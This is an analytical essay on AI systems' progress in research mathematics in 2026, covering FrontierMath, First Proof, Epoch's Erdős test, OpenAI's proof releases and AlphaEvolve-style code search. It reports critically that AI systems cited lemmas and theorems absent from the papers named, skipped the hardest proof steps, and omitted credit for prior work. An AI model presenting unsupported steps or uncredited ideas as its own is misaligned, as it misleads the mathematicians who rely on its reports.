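Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the announced breakthroughs an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. Whether bounded runs are sufficient for such work depends on how often they succeed and how much they cost.

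### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the final answer

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred expert-level problems, most of them private. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can mark it. When Tier 4, the hardest group, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

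The first score was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a different set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI published that set in June 2026, in an update that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made nearly half of the original problems impossible to score on, 5% overall would have meant less than 10% on the rest. Another concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof*.

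The tiling problem that both gold-level systems failed to solve at the 2025 olympiad shows why a final answer tests less than a proof. For small grids, a program can find the smallest number of tiles by trying every arrangement. The minimum is 2 tiles for a grid two squares wide, 4 for three and 5 for four. From cases like these, a solver might guess that a grid n squares wide needs n + ⌈2√n⌉ − 3 tiles, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. For n = 2,025 this gives 2,112, which is correct. A program that marks only the number would give the solver full credit, even without an explanation of why 2,111 tiles would be too few.

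Most research problems require a proof of a general statement, so they have no numerical answer to guess. Another Epoch AI test gets around this by using only open problems whose solution is an object a program can check, such as a graph with a certain property. Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. But the required object may not exist, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch's estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable in this form.

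### Ten unpublished lemmas

First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, tests AI systems on research-level proofs. In February 2026, the mathematicians released ten unpublished questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered in about five pages or less. Most were lemmas from larger works. They posted the answers encrypted and gave everyone about a week to try the questions. They did not grade the entries, and Abouzaid and colleagues stressed that the questions were not yet a benchmark. Before the release, they had given public models from OpenAI and Google one attempt at each question. Only two of the ten proofs were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

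OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training. The model solved two problems early in the week and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so the entry came from several versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising and asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted by The Sociable, listed six proofs as probably correct but admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". OpenAI later withdrew its claim for Problem 2 based on the official commentary, leaving five.

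Google DeepMind's entry came from Aletheia, a research agent in which one part writes proofs and another checks them. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged and gave no help while the system worked. They ran two versions with different base models. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems and no solution for the other four.

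The researchers then chose the better proof for each problem. Most of the experts they consulted judged all six chosen proofs correct, though the vote on Problem 8 was five to two. On its own, one version had four correct proofs and the other had five, including the disputed one. Human selection therefore added one or two correct proofs, even in the entry with the stricter rules.

Only three problems appear in both companies' claims, which together cover eight of the ten. Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, however, gives a total of at least six across all entrants. The organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check, and in some cases could not tell how much of the work people had done.

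### Later rounds under the organisers' control

The organisers ran the systems themselves in the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems in one attempt, with no human input. The systems had to use publicly available models but had no limit on tokens.

Thirty specialists graded the proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. A proof with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the correction.

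| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

The first two systems are scaffolds built mainly around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus is a scaffold around a Gemini model. Between them, the four systems solved seven problems. The UCLA scaffold solved the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems it completed, compared with four for the model alone, but cost about $350 per problem instead of $12, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). It returned nothing on Problem 6 because calls to OpenAI's servers kept failing. The organisers thought it would probably have solved that problem, since the model alone did.

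One of the problems can be stated simply in terms of shareholders who each own a fraction of a company and vote yes independently with probability p. For which values of p do the yes votes represent at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided? If three shareholders own equal fractions and p = 0.4, at least two must vote yes to reach 40% of the shares. This happens with probability only 35.2%, so p = 0.4 does not meet the condition.

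The mathematicians who contributed the problem suspected that every p up to 1/3 works, but had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for two families of fractions, one of them apparently new, and the referees passed its partial answer. ChatGPT and the UCLA scaffold claimed to have proved it for every p up to 1/3, but they used lemmas that do not appear in the papers they cited.

Such errors were common. Referees found that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest ones. For Problem 4, in geometry, ChatGPT deduced the required result from a theorem that does not appear in the paper it cited, an earlier one by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem.

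The time a problem had taken people was a poor predictor of how well the systems did on it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months in all, but ChatGPT solved it for $11. Guth's problem had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

The organisers had tried the ten problems beforehand on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models had solved any of them. The pass rates may therefore be lower than they would be on unscreened research lemmas.

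The third round, in October 2026, allowed solutions of up to 12 pages and penalized wrong proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, cost about $2,000 and solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists models from Anthropic and Google among those ProofCouncil called, so its lead over Astra is not due to its scaffold alone. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

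### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

First Proof's problems all have short solutions that someone has already found. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, consists of open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had criticised the use of the full list to measure AI because many of the problems were obscure and turned out to be easy. For this test he picked the 68 that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Each solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

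A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, in one attempt, within $300 and 72 hours. It can run programs, delegate work to subagents, keep notes and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access. A separate program checks each proof and confirms that the theorem is exactly the one Epoch AI specified.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 2.9%. One took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

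Astra also solved a third problem in this run, but went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded the third solution, which had cost $405.

That solution disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". He considered sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. He conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The largest number is 8/16 of 2ⁿ in the first example and 7/16 in the second, and mathematicians had already reduced this ratio to about 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be as small as one likes.

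Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The two official solutions were repeatable, since Astra solved one of those problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two in one of three.

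On 56 other problems, it failed in all 172 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, all 172 would fail about once in 7,000 times. With a 1% chance, they would all fail 18% of the time, so these problems may be only slightly too hard for it.

### What the success rates leave out

GPT-6 Astra took all three kinds of test, with very different results.

| Test | What the system must produce | Result |
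|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The answer to a solved problem | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third round | A proof of an unpublished result | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A Lean proof or disproof of an open conjecture | 2 of 68 |

The tests also differ in budget and subject, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one requirement. Writing a proof in Lean can itself add a lot of work. Epoch AI cites an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

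The extra attempts on the Erdős problems show how misleading a list of successes could be. The cheapest solution to each of the five problems cost between $47 and $617, for a total of $1,586. A company that announced only these runs could truthfully say that its model had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600. With the failures included, the cost was more than $44,000 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution under the official limit.

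By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss in *On mass-produced math*. These solutions are further evidence of what AI can do, but they can't be compared with Astra's two because they weren't produced under Epoch's limits. Bloom's choice of problems also reflects his own judgment. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

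The later First Proof rounds and the Erdős test are better evidence for the separation claim than the olympiads, because the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help. The Erdős system kept notes and a to-do list within a run, but these may not have mattered much. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test on other open conjectures in which a simpler agent with few tools did equally well.

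The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. Abouzaid and colleagues describe proving a well-formed statement as the last and most measurable stage of research. Grigori Perelman, for instance, could prove the Poincaré conjecture only after William Thurston found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton invented a new kind of dynamics for them. The organisers of First Proof do not yet know how to test whether AI can do such work. One of them, Nikhil Srivastava, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, one of which was really good.

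## Open problems solved in single runs

Epoch AI and the organisers of First Proof reported failures along with successes. Developers that run their own tests on open problems choose which problems to try and which results to announce. Most of the famous AI proofs of 2026 came from such tests at OpenAI.

### What "open" means on a list

In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

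The search was still useful, because a solution can go unnoticed for decades if its author used different terminology. Terence Tao sees literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But finding an existing proof is a different achievement from inventing one. The difference matters even more when a developer runs a system over a long list of problems, as Google did with about 700 Erdős problems, because the ones it appears to solve most easily may be those that someone has already solved.

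By April 2026, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck was claiming more than ten new solutions worthy of academic journals, as The Decoder reports.

### More pairs at the same distance

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

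The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. For five points, the maximum is seven of the ten pairs. Mathematicians don't know how to find the exact maximum for large n, so they look for arrangements with many such pairs and for limits that no arrangement can exceed.

Erdős's own arrangement was a square grid (SoylentNews, 2026, reposting Ars Technica). If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point inside the grid has four neighbours at that distance. Each pair contains two points, so n points form about 2n such pairs.

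Including diagonals gives more pairs. Measured in grid steps, each point has four partners at distance 5 along its own row and column. It has eight more that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of five turns every distance of 5 into 1, so each point now has 12 partners and the grid has about 6n pairs. Using the distance √1105 instead gives 32 partners and about 16n pairs, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²).

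Larger grids allow more partners per point, but the number of partners eventually grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that every other arrangement has the same limit. To disprove this, the model had to construct ever larger sets of points in which the average number of partners grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n. Even n^0.01 would be enough to overtake the grid eventually, although it grows tenfold only when the number of points grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰.

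The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The Ars Technica article describes the proof as a clever application of existing ideas, with no new technique. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks and used related methods on other problems.

OpenAI had shown the proof to several mathematicians before the announcement. One of them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, called it the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* notes that people had to rewrite the proof to make it clear.

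*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, published by Marcus, notes that a chain of reasoning did the kind of systematic search that usually needs much more intricate scaffolding. This matters for the separation claim because even a scaffold that holds the goal and keeps calling the model seems to have been unnecessary.

### An instruction not to give up

In July, OpenAI published another proof to coincide with the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. It came from the graph-theory run with up to 64 agents that ended in just under an hour, and it addressed the cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. The conjecture says that in almost any graph, one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use each edge twice. The conjecture excludes graphs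 in which a single line is the only connection between two parts, since no loop can contain that line.

*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) describes the prompt, which OpenAI published. It told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". The model needed much less than eight hours of elapsed time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the necessary effort.

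Mathematicians have often noticed that language models try to avoid working on an open problem by citing earlier failures. A system with a strong drive to solve the problem would not need to be told to continue. Here the persistence came at least partly from the prompt, which people can change for the next run.

Noga Alon of Princeton University was surprised by how short the proof was. Like the unit-distance result, it mostly combined methods that people had already tried. Sutherland suspects that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an accessible solution can go undiscovered. He expects AI to find more such solutions.

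### Ten results for $2,000 in all

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. One improved the upper limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Another showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, are not sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it faithfully. Two of the ten together resolved three Erdős problems.

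According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions used tokens worth roughly $2,000 at the prices of the older Sol model. That averages about $200 per solution and excludes the later stages, in which people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model formalized each argument in Lean.

It also didn't include the problems that Astra had failed to solve. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown acknowledging that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, although it hadn't spent much on each. Counting the failures can change the cost a lot, as it did in Epoch AI's Erdős test.

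The blog also quotes a report that two models already on sale, Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable, proved the existence of non-sofic groups in ordinary chat windows after the announcement. If so, this result did not require an unreleased model. But whoever tried those models already knew that AI could solve the problem and that such groups exist. OpenAI had to find this out by trying many problems, and the price of a repeat run does not include that search.

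### Ideas without credit

Some of the August proofs relied on recent work that OpenAI had not properly credited. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised the central argument of the ball-packing proof from a paper he had co-written in 2016. He told *Scientific American* ("OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say") that the omissions looked "completely systematic" and pointed to misconduct.

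Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the non-sofic result until he read it closely. Its key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. OpenAI had claimed in its first announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas correctly in the manuscript, and he blamed the publicity around it.

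OpenAI reworded the announcement. It told the magazine that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week.

The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood had made a similar complaint about the unit-distance proof in May. She said that she and her colleagues had found very similar ideas in earlier papers that the proof did not credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said this would be professional malpractice in a person who knew those papers. A language model may reproduce an idea from its training text with no record of its source, so crediting sources honestly requires a separate search after the proof is finished.

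Missing citations don't make a proof wrong, but they make the run look more inventive than it was. The non-sofic proof is good evidence that a model can find and combine two scattered ideas, but weaker evidence that bounded runs could replace the research programmes that produced them.

### One prompt, one agent

The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a faster way to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). Making the matrices ten times as wide and tall increases the work about 178-fold with the new method, compared with 234-fold with the previous best. thezvi quotes a commenter who points out that the method is not yet practical.

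OpenAI says that most results came from a single fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions: a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and a case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. People also edited the text of the zeta-function result for readability.

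Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the October system was simpler than the 64-agent run in July, and the average result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

Sutherland replied that until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified". His objection applies even where the proof is correct, because a Lean file can confirm a theorem but not how many attempts the system made or whether someone gave it a hint.

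OpenAI has released little that would help outsiders check its work. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published neither the model's name nor the prompts, though at least one line of the main prompt has become public. Engadget reports that computing times for individual problems are also missing.

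Some inaccuracies in OpenAI's account would matter more than others for the separation claim. If the company had made twenty attempts at each problem, the success rate would be lower, but each attempt would still be a bounded run. But if OpenAI's mathematicians had suggested the decisive idea, or had read the failed attempts and pointed the model in a better direction, they would have done part of the problem-solving.

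The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had recommended that companies not test advanced problems on internal models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* summarises the group's concern about a two-tier system in which AI companies leave the rest of the field behind. A test on a public model would also have let Sutherland try to repeat the results.

### A yield of about 9%

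OpenAI put roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If each of the 372 families counts as one solved problem, the yield is 9.3%.

This is not a normal success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, and the model may have solved other problems. But some of the published results may be wrong or incomplete, and others make progress on a problem without solving it. A normal success rate would also require a list of the 4,000 problems, which would show how difficult they were.

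Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 problems were fairly easy ones that experts had neglected, and the other 3,600 were hard. A model that solved 93% of the first group and none of the second would have the same 9.3% yield. A mathematician who gave it a hard problem would have no chance of success, although the average suggests about one in eleven. The names of the failed problems would help her judge which estimate is closer to the truth. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

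The average of three hours also covers only the results OpenAI selected. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it spent 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per published family. The actual total could be higher, because a model may stop early when it finds a proof and use its whole budget when it doesn't.

A large sweep also gives a model many chances to make convincing mistakes. If it wrote wrong proofs that passed its own checks for 1% of the 3,628 problems outside the published families, it would add 36 false results, about a tenth of the number of families in the release. A developer who publishes hundreds of results from thousands of attempts therefore needs a more reliable check than one who announces a single proof after experts have read it.

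### Lean proofs and withdrawals

The August results all had Lean proofs, but many of the October ones did not. OpenAI announced "many" formalizations but gave no number. Hindustan Times reported that 127 of the solved problems had formalizations, which is 34% of 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, and Infobae attributes the same figure to OpenAI's repository. If each family has one main result, that is about 156.

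OpenAI had promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so the higher figure may be more recent. The two reports may also have counted different things. By either count, more than half of the main results had no Lean proof.

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. It had found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. None of the three belonged to a group of results with Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs and correct claims, and 719 remained.

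OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A representative also said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

Experts have been slow to confirm the rest, partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory, considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received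 it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This seems a reasonable estimate for now. Experts had not had time to read everything, so three withdrawals out of 722 may understate the error rate. Citations may have improved since August, at least in the manuscripts that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile looked at. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases.

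On 26 October, the company announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It released the model's output for the other two but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Waiting lowers the risk of publishing a wrong proof but also prevents other experts from finding mistakes.

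### Who asked the questions

OpenAI says it posed the 4,000 problems, but it has not explained where they all came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model itself had posed some of them. According to Infobae, the company did not answer the magazine's question about this.

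How the questions were chosen affects what the release can show about agency. If one run generated a list of questions and OpenAI's staff chose some for later runs, or if the model rephrased known conjectures, people still decided what the system worked on. But a system that proposed a question, judged it worth pursuing and started the next run without human approval would be choosing its own goals, at least within mathematics. The claim that problem-solving is separate from agency would then lose many of its best examples, even if each proof still took only three hours.

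In another case, a run stopped at its assigned problem even though its proof also solved a harder, more valuable one. New Scientist reported on 4 December that outside researchers had found the second solution in a proof OpenAI had published. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* explains that the harder problem concerned the minimum size of certain logical circuits and that nobody had set it as the model's main task. It took readers with wider interests to notice the solution, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University was among those who recognised its importance.

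### Whether Erdős problems suit short runs

Erdős was unusually good at finding deep questions that are simple to state. His problems suit a bounded run because a prompt can contain the whole problem in a few lines, and the model doesn't have to learn the aims of a research programme first. Some of his conjectures can also be disproved by a single construction, as the unit-distance conjecture was. For that problem, a solver could look for a better arrangement of points without developing a general theory of all arrangements.

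There are a great many open problems, and some have had little attention. Solving these may require a technique from a field that the few people who studied them did not know. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature has an advantage on these problems. It can also try dozens of unpromising combinations of techniques in an afternoon, which few mathematicians would do for an obscure problem.

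But many Erdős problems are still hard for AI systems. Within Epoch AI's limits, Astra solved only two of the 68 that Bloom selected for their interest and difficulty. The successes also extend beyond Erdős's list. Eight of the ten August results concerned other problems, in subjects such as quantum computing and cryptography, and the October manuscripts cover most areas of mathematics.

For the solved problems from outside the list, as for those on it, someone had already turned a vague interest into a precise question. Sutherland's idea that some famous problems have accessible solutions nobody looked for could also help explain these results. If he is right, the first sweep of a list should find most of the accessible solutions, and a second sweep with the same model and budget should find far fewer. OpenAI could test this on the roughly 3,600 remaining problems.

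## Evolutionary code search with automatic evaluators

When a single run on an open problem fails, the next run usually starts from nothing. In evolutionary code search, a scaffold instead stores the programs a model writes, along with their scores from an automatic evaluator, and shows some of them to the model in later calls. This is useful for problems whose answers vary in quality, such as finding a tighter packing or a faster program, because a poor answer can be the starting point for a better one.

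### The loop and a small example

```
database = [(first_program, evaluate(first_program))]
while budget_left():
    parent, others = pick(database)
    prompt = describe_task(parent, others)
    change = model(prompt)
    child  = apply(change, parent)
    score  = evaluate(child)
    database.add(child, score)
return best(database)
```

People write the first program and the evaluator and set the budget. The `pick` function favours high-scoring programs but sometimes chooses others, because a mediocre program may contain a useful idea.

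Suppose the task is to place five circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator adds up the radii, but returns 0 if any circles overlap or cross the edge. This run and its scores are invented, but the geometry is correct. The first program divides the square into a 3 × 3 grid and puts a circle of radius 1/6 in five of the cells, for a score of 0.833.

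- **Round 1:** The model sees this program and proposes a circle of radius 0.25 in each quarter of the square, with a fifth of radius 0.10 in the gap in the middle. The score is 1.100.
- **Round 2:** The scaffold picks the new program, and the model increases the middle radius to 0.15. The circle now overlaps the other four, so the score is 0.
- **Round 3:** The scaffold goes back to the program from round 1 and includes the failed one in the prompt. The model replaces the fixed middle radius with a formula for the largest circle that fits, √0.125 − 0.25. The score is 1.1036.

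In the third call, the model can use the mistake from round 2 only because the scaffold included the failed program in the prompt. The loop would work just as well if each call went to a different company's model.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The method became well known through FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues paired a language model with an evaluator to filter out the plausible but incorrect statements such models often make.

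One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the maximum is four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the largest set previously known had 496 of the 6,561 points, and FunSearch found a larger one.

FunSearch looked for programs that generate such sets instead of changing the sets point by point. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can help. Many of the best mathematical objects are regular enough for a short program to describe, while a messy object that is hard to improve but not the best may have no short description. A search among short programs is therefore less likely to get stuck on the messy ones.

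In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented a much more general successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
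| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Scores per program | One | One or more |

### The prompt, the edits and the database

To use AlphaEvolve, a person marks the parts of a program that the system may change and writes an evaluator. Each prompt to the model contains the current program, several earlier ones with their scores, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers. The scaffold can randomize the prompt's wording to get more varied suggestions. The model can also propose instructions for later prompts. The scaffold stores these instructions in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs.

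For long programs, the model returns a list of edits, each quoting the exact lines to find and giving their replacements. In round 3 of the packing example, the model would quote the line that sets the middle radius to 0.10 and write the replacement line, which contains the formula, below it. The first version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and supplied many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied fewer but better ones.

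If AlphaEvolve's database kept only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be small variations on one idea. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods. One, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group. The other divides programs into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

Evaluating one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages of increasing difficulty and drop those that do badly in the early stages. Suppose a full test takes ten hours, a quick first test takes six minutes, and 5% of 1,000 programs pass the first test. Testing in stages then takes 600 hours instead of 10,000. But it can discard a program that does badly on easy cases and would have done well on hard ones.

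### Removing one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them and running the system on two tasks. One was finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the other was finding how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the best known number of balls from 592 to 593.

In one version, the model received the first program every time, so no call could build on an earlier one. Another version left the background information out of the prompt. For the matrix task, other versions evolved only one part of the program, used only a small model, or did not evolve the instructions. Each change made the average result over three runs clearly worse for the same computing budget.

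Comparing the full system with the version without evolution comes close to testing the sufficiency claim, because both used the same models and budget but only the full system stored progress. Stored progress helped a lot. But in Drexler's account, people look at the results of short runs and decide what to try next, and nobody did this in the version without evolution. The comparison therefore shows that some kind of memory between calls is valuable, but it doesn't show that software has to manage that memory.

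### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and then to each product of blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

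AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The percentage reduction grows with the size of the matrix, because the method can treat large blocks as if they were single numbers. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, it can be applied at six levels, which reduces the number of multiplications to (48/49)⁶ of what it was, or by about 12%. The running time also depends on the additions.

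AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error, and made 15 successive changes to it. Some changes added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and others pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so a method counted only if it worked exactly after rounding.

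Novikov and colleagues call the result the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. They acknowledge that an earlier system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other known methods with fewer than 49 multiplications cannot be applied to blocks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic point out in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) that someone had already announced a similar result, which makes it less clear that this one was the first.

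Their own contribution was a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method, leaving only fractions, and keeps the 48 multiplications. The method therefore works in any number system that allows division by 2. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, later reduced the rounding errors but used slightly more operations. AlphaEvolve's evaluator had counted only multiplications, so these improvements had to come from people who cared about other uses of the method.

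### Gains inside Google's own systems

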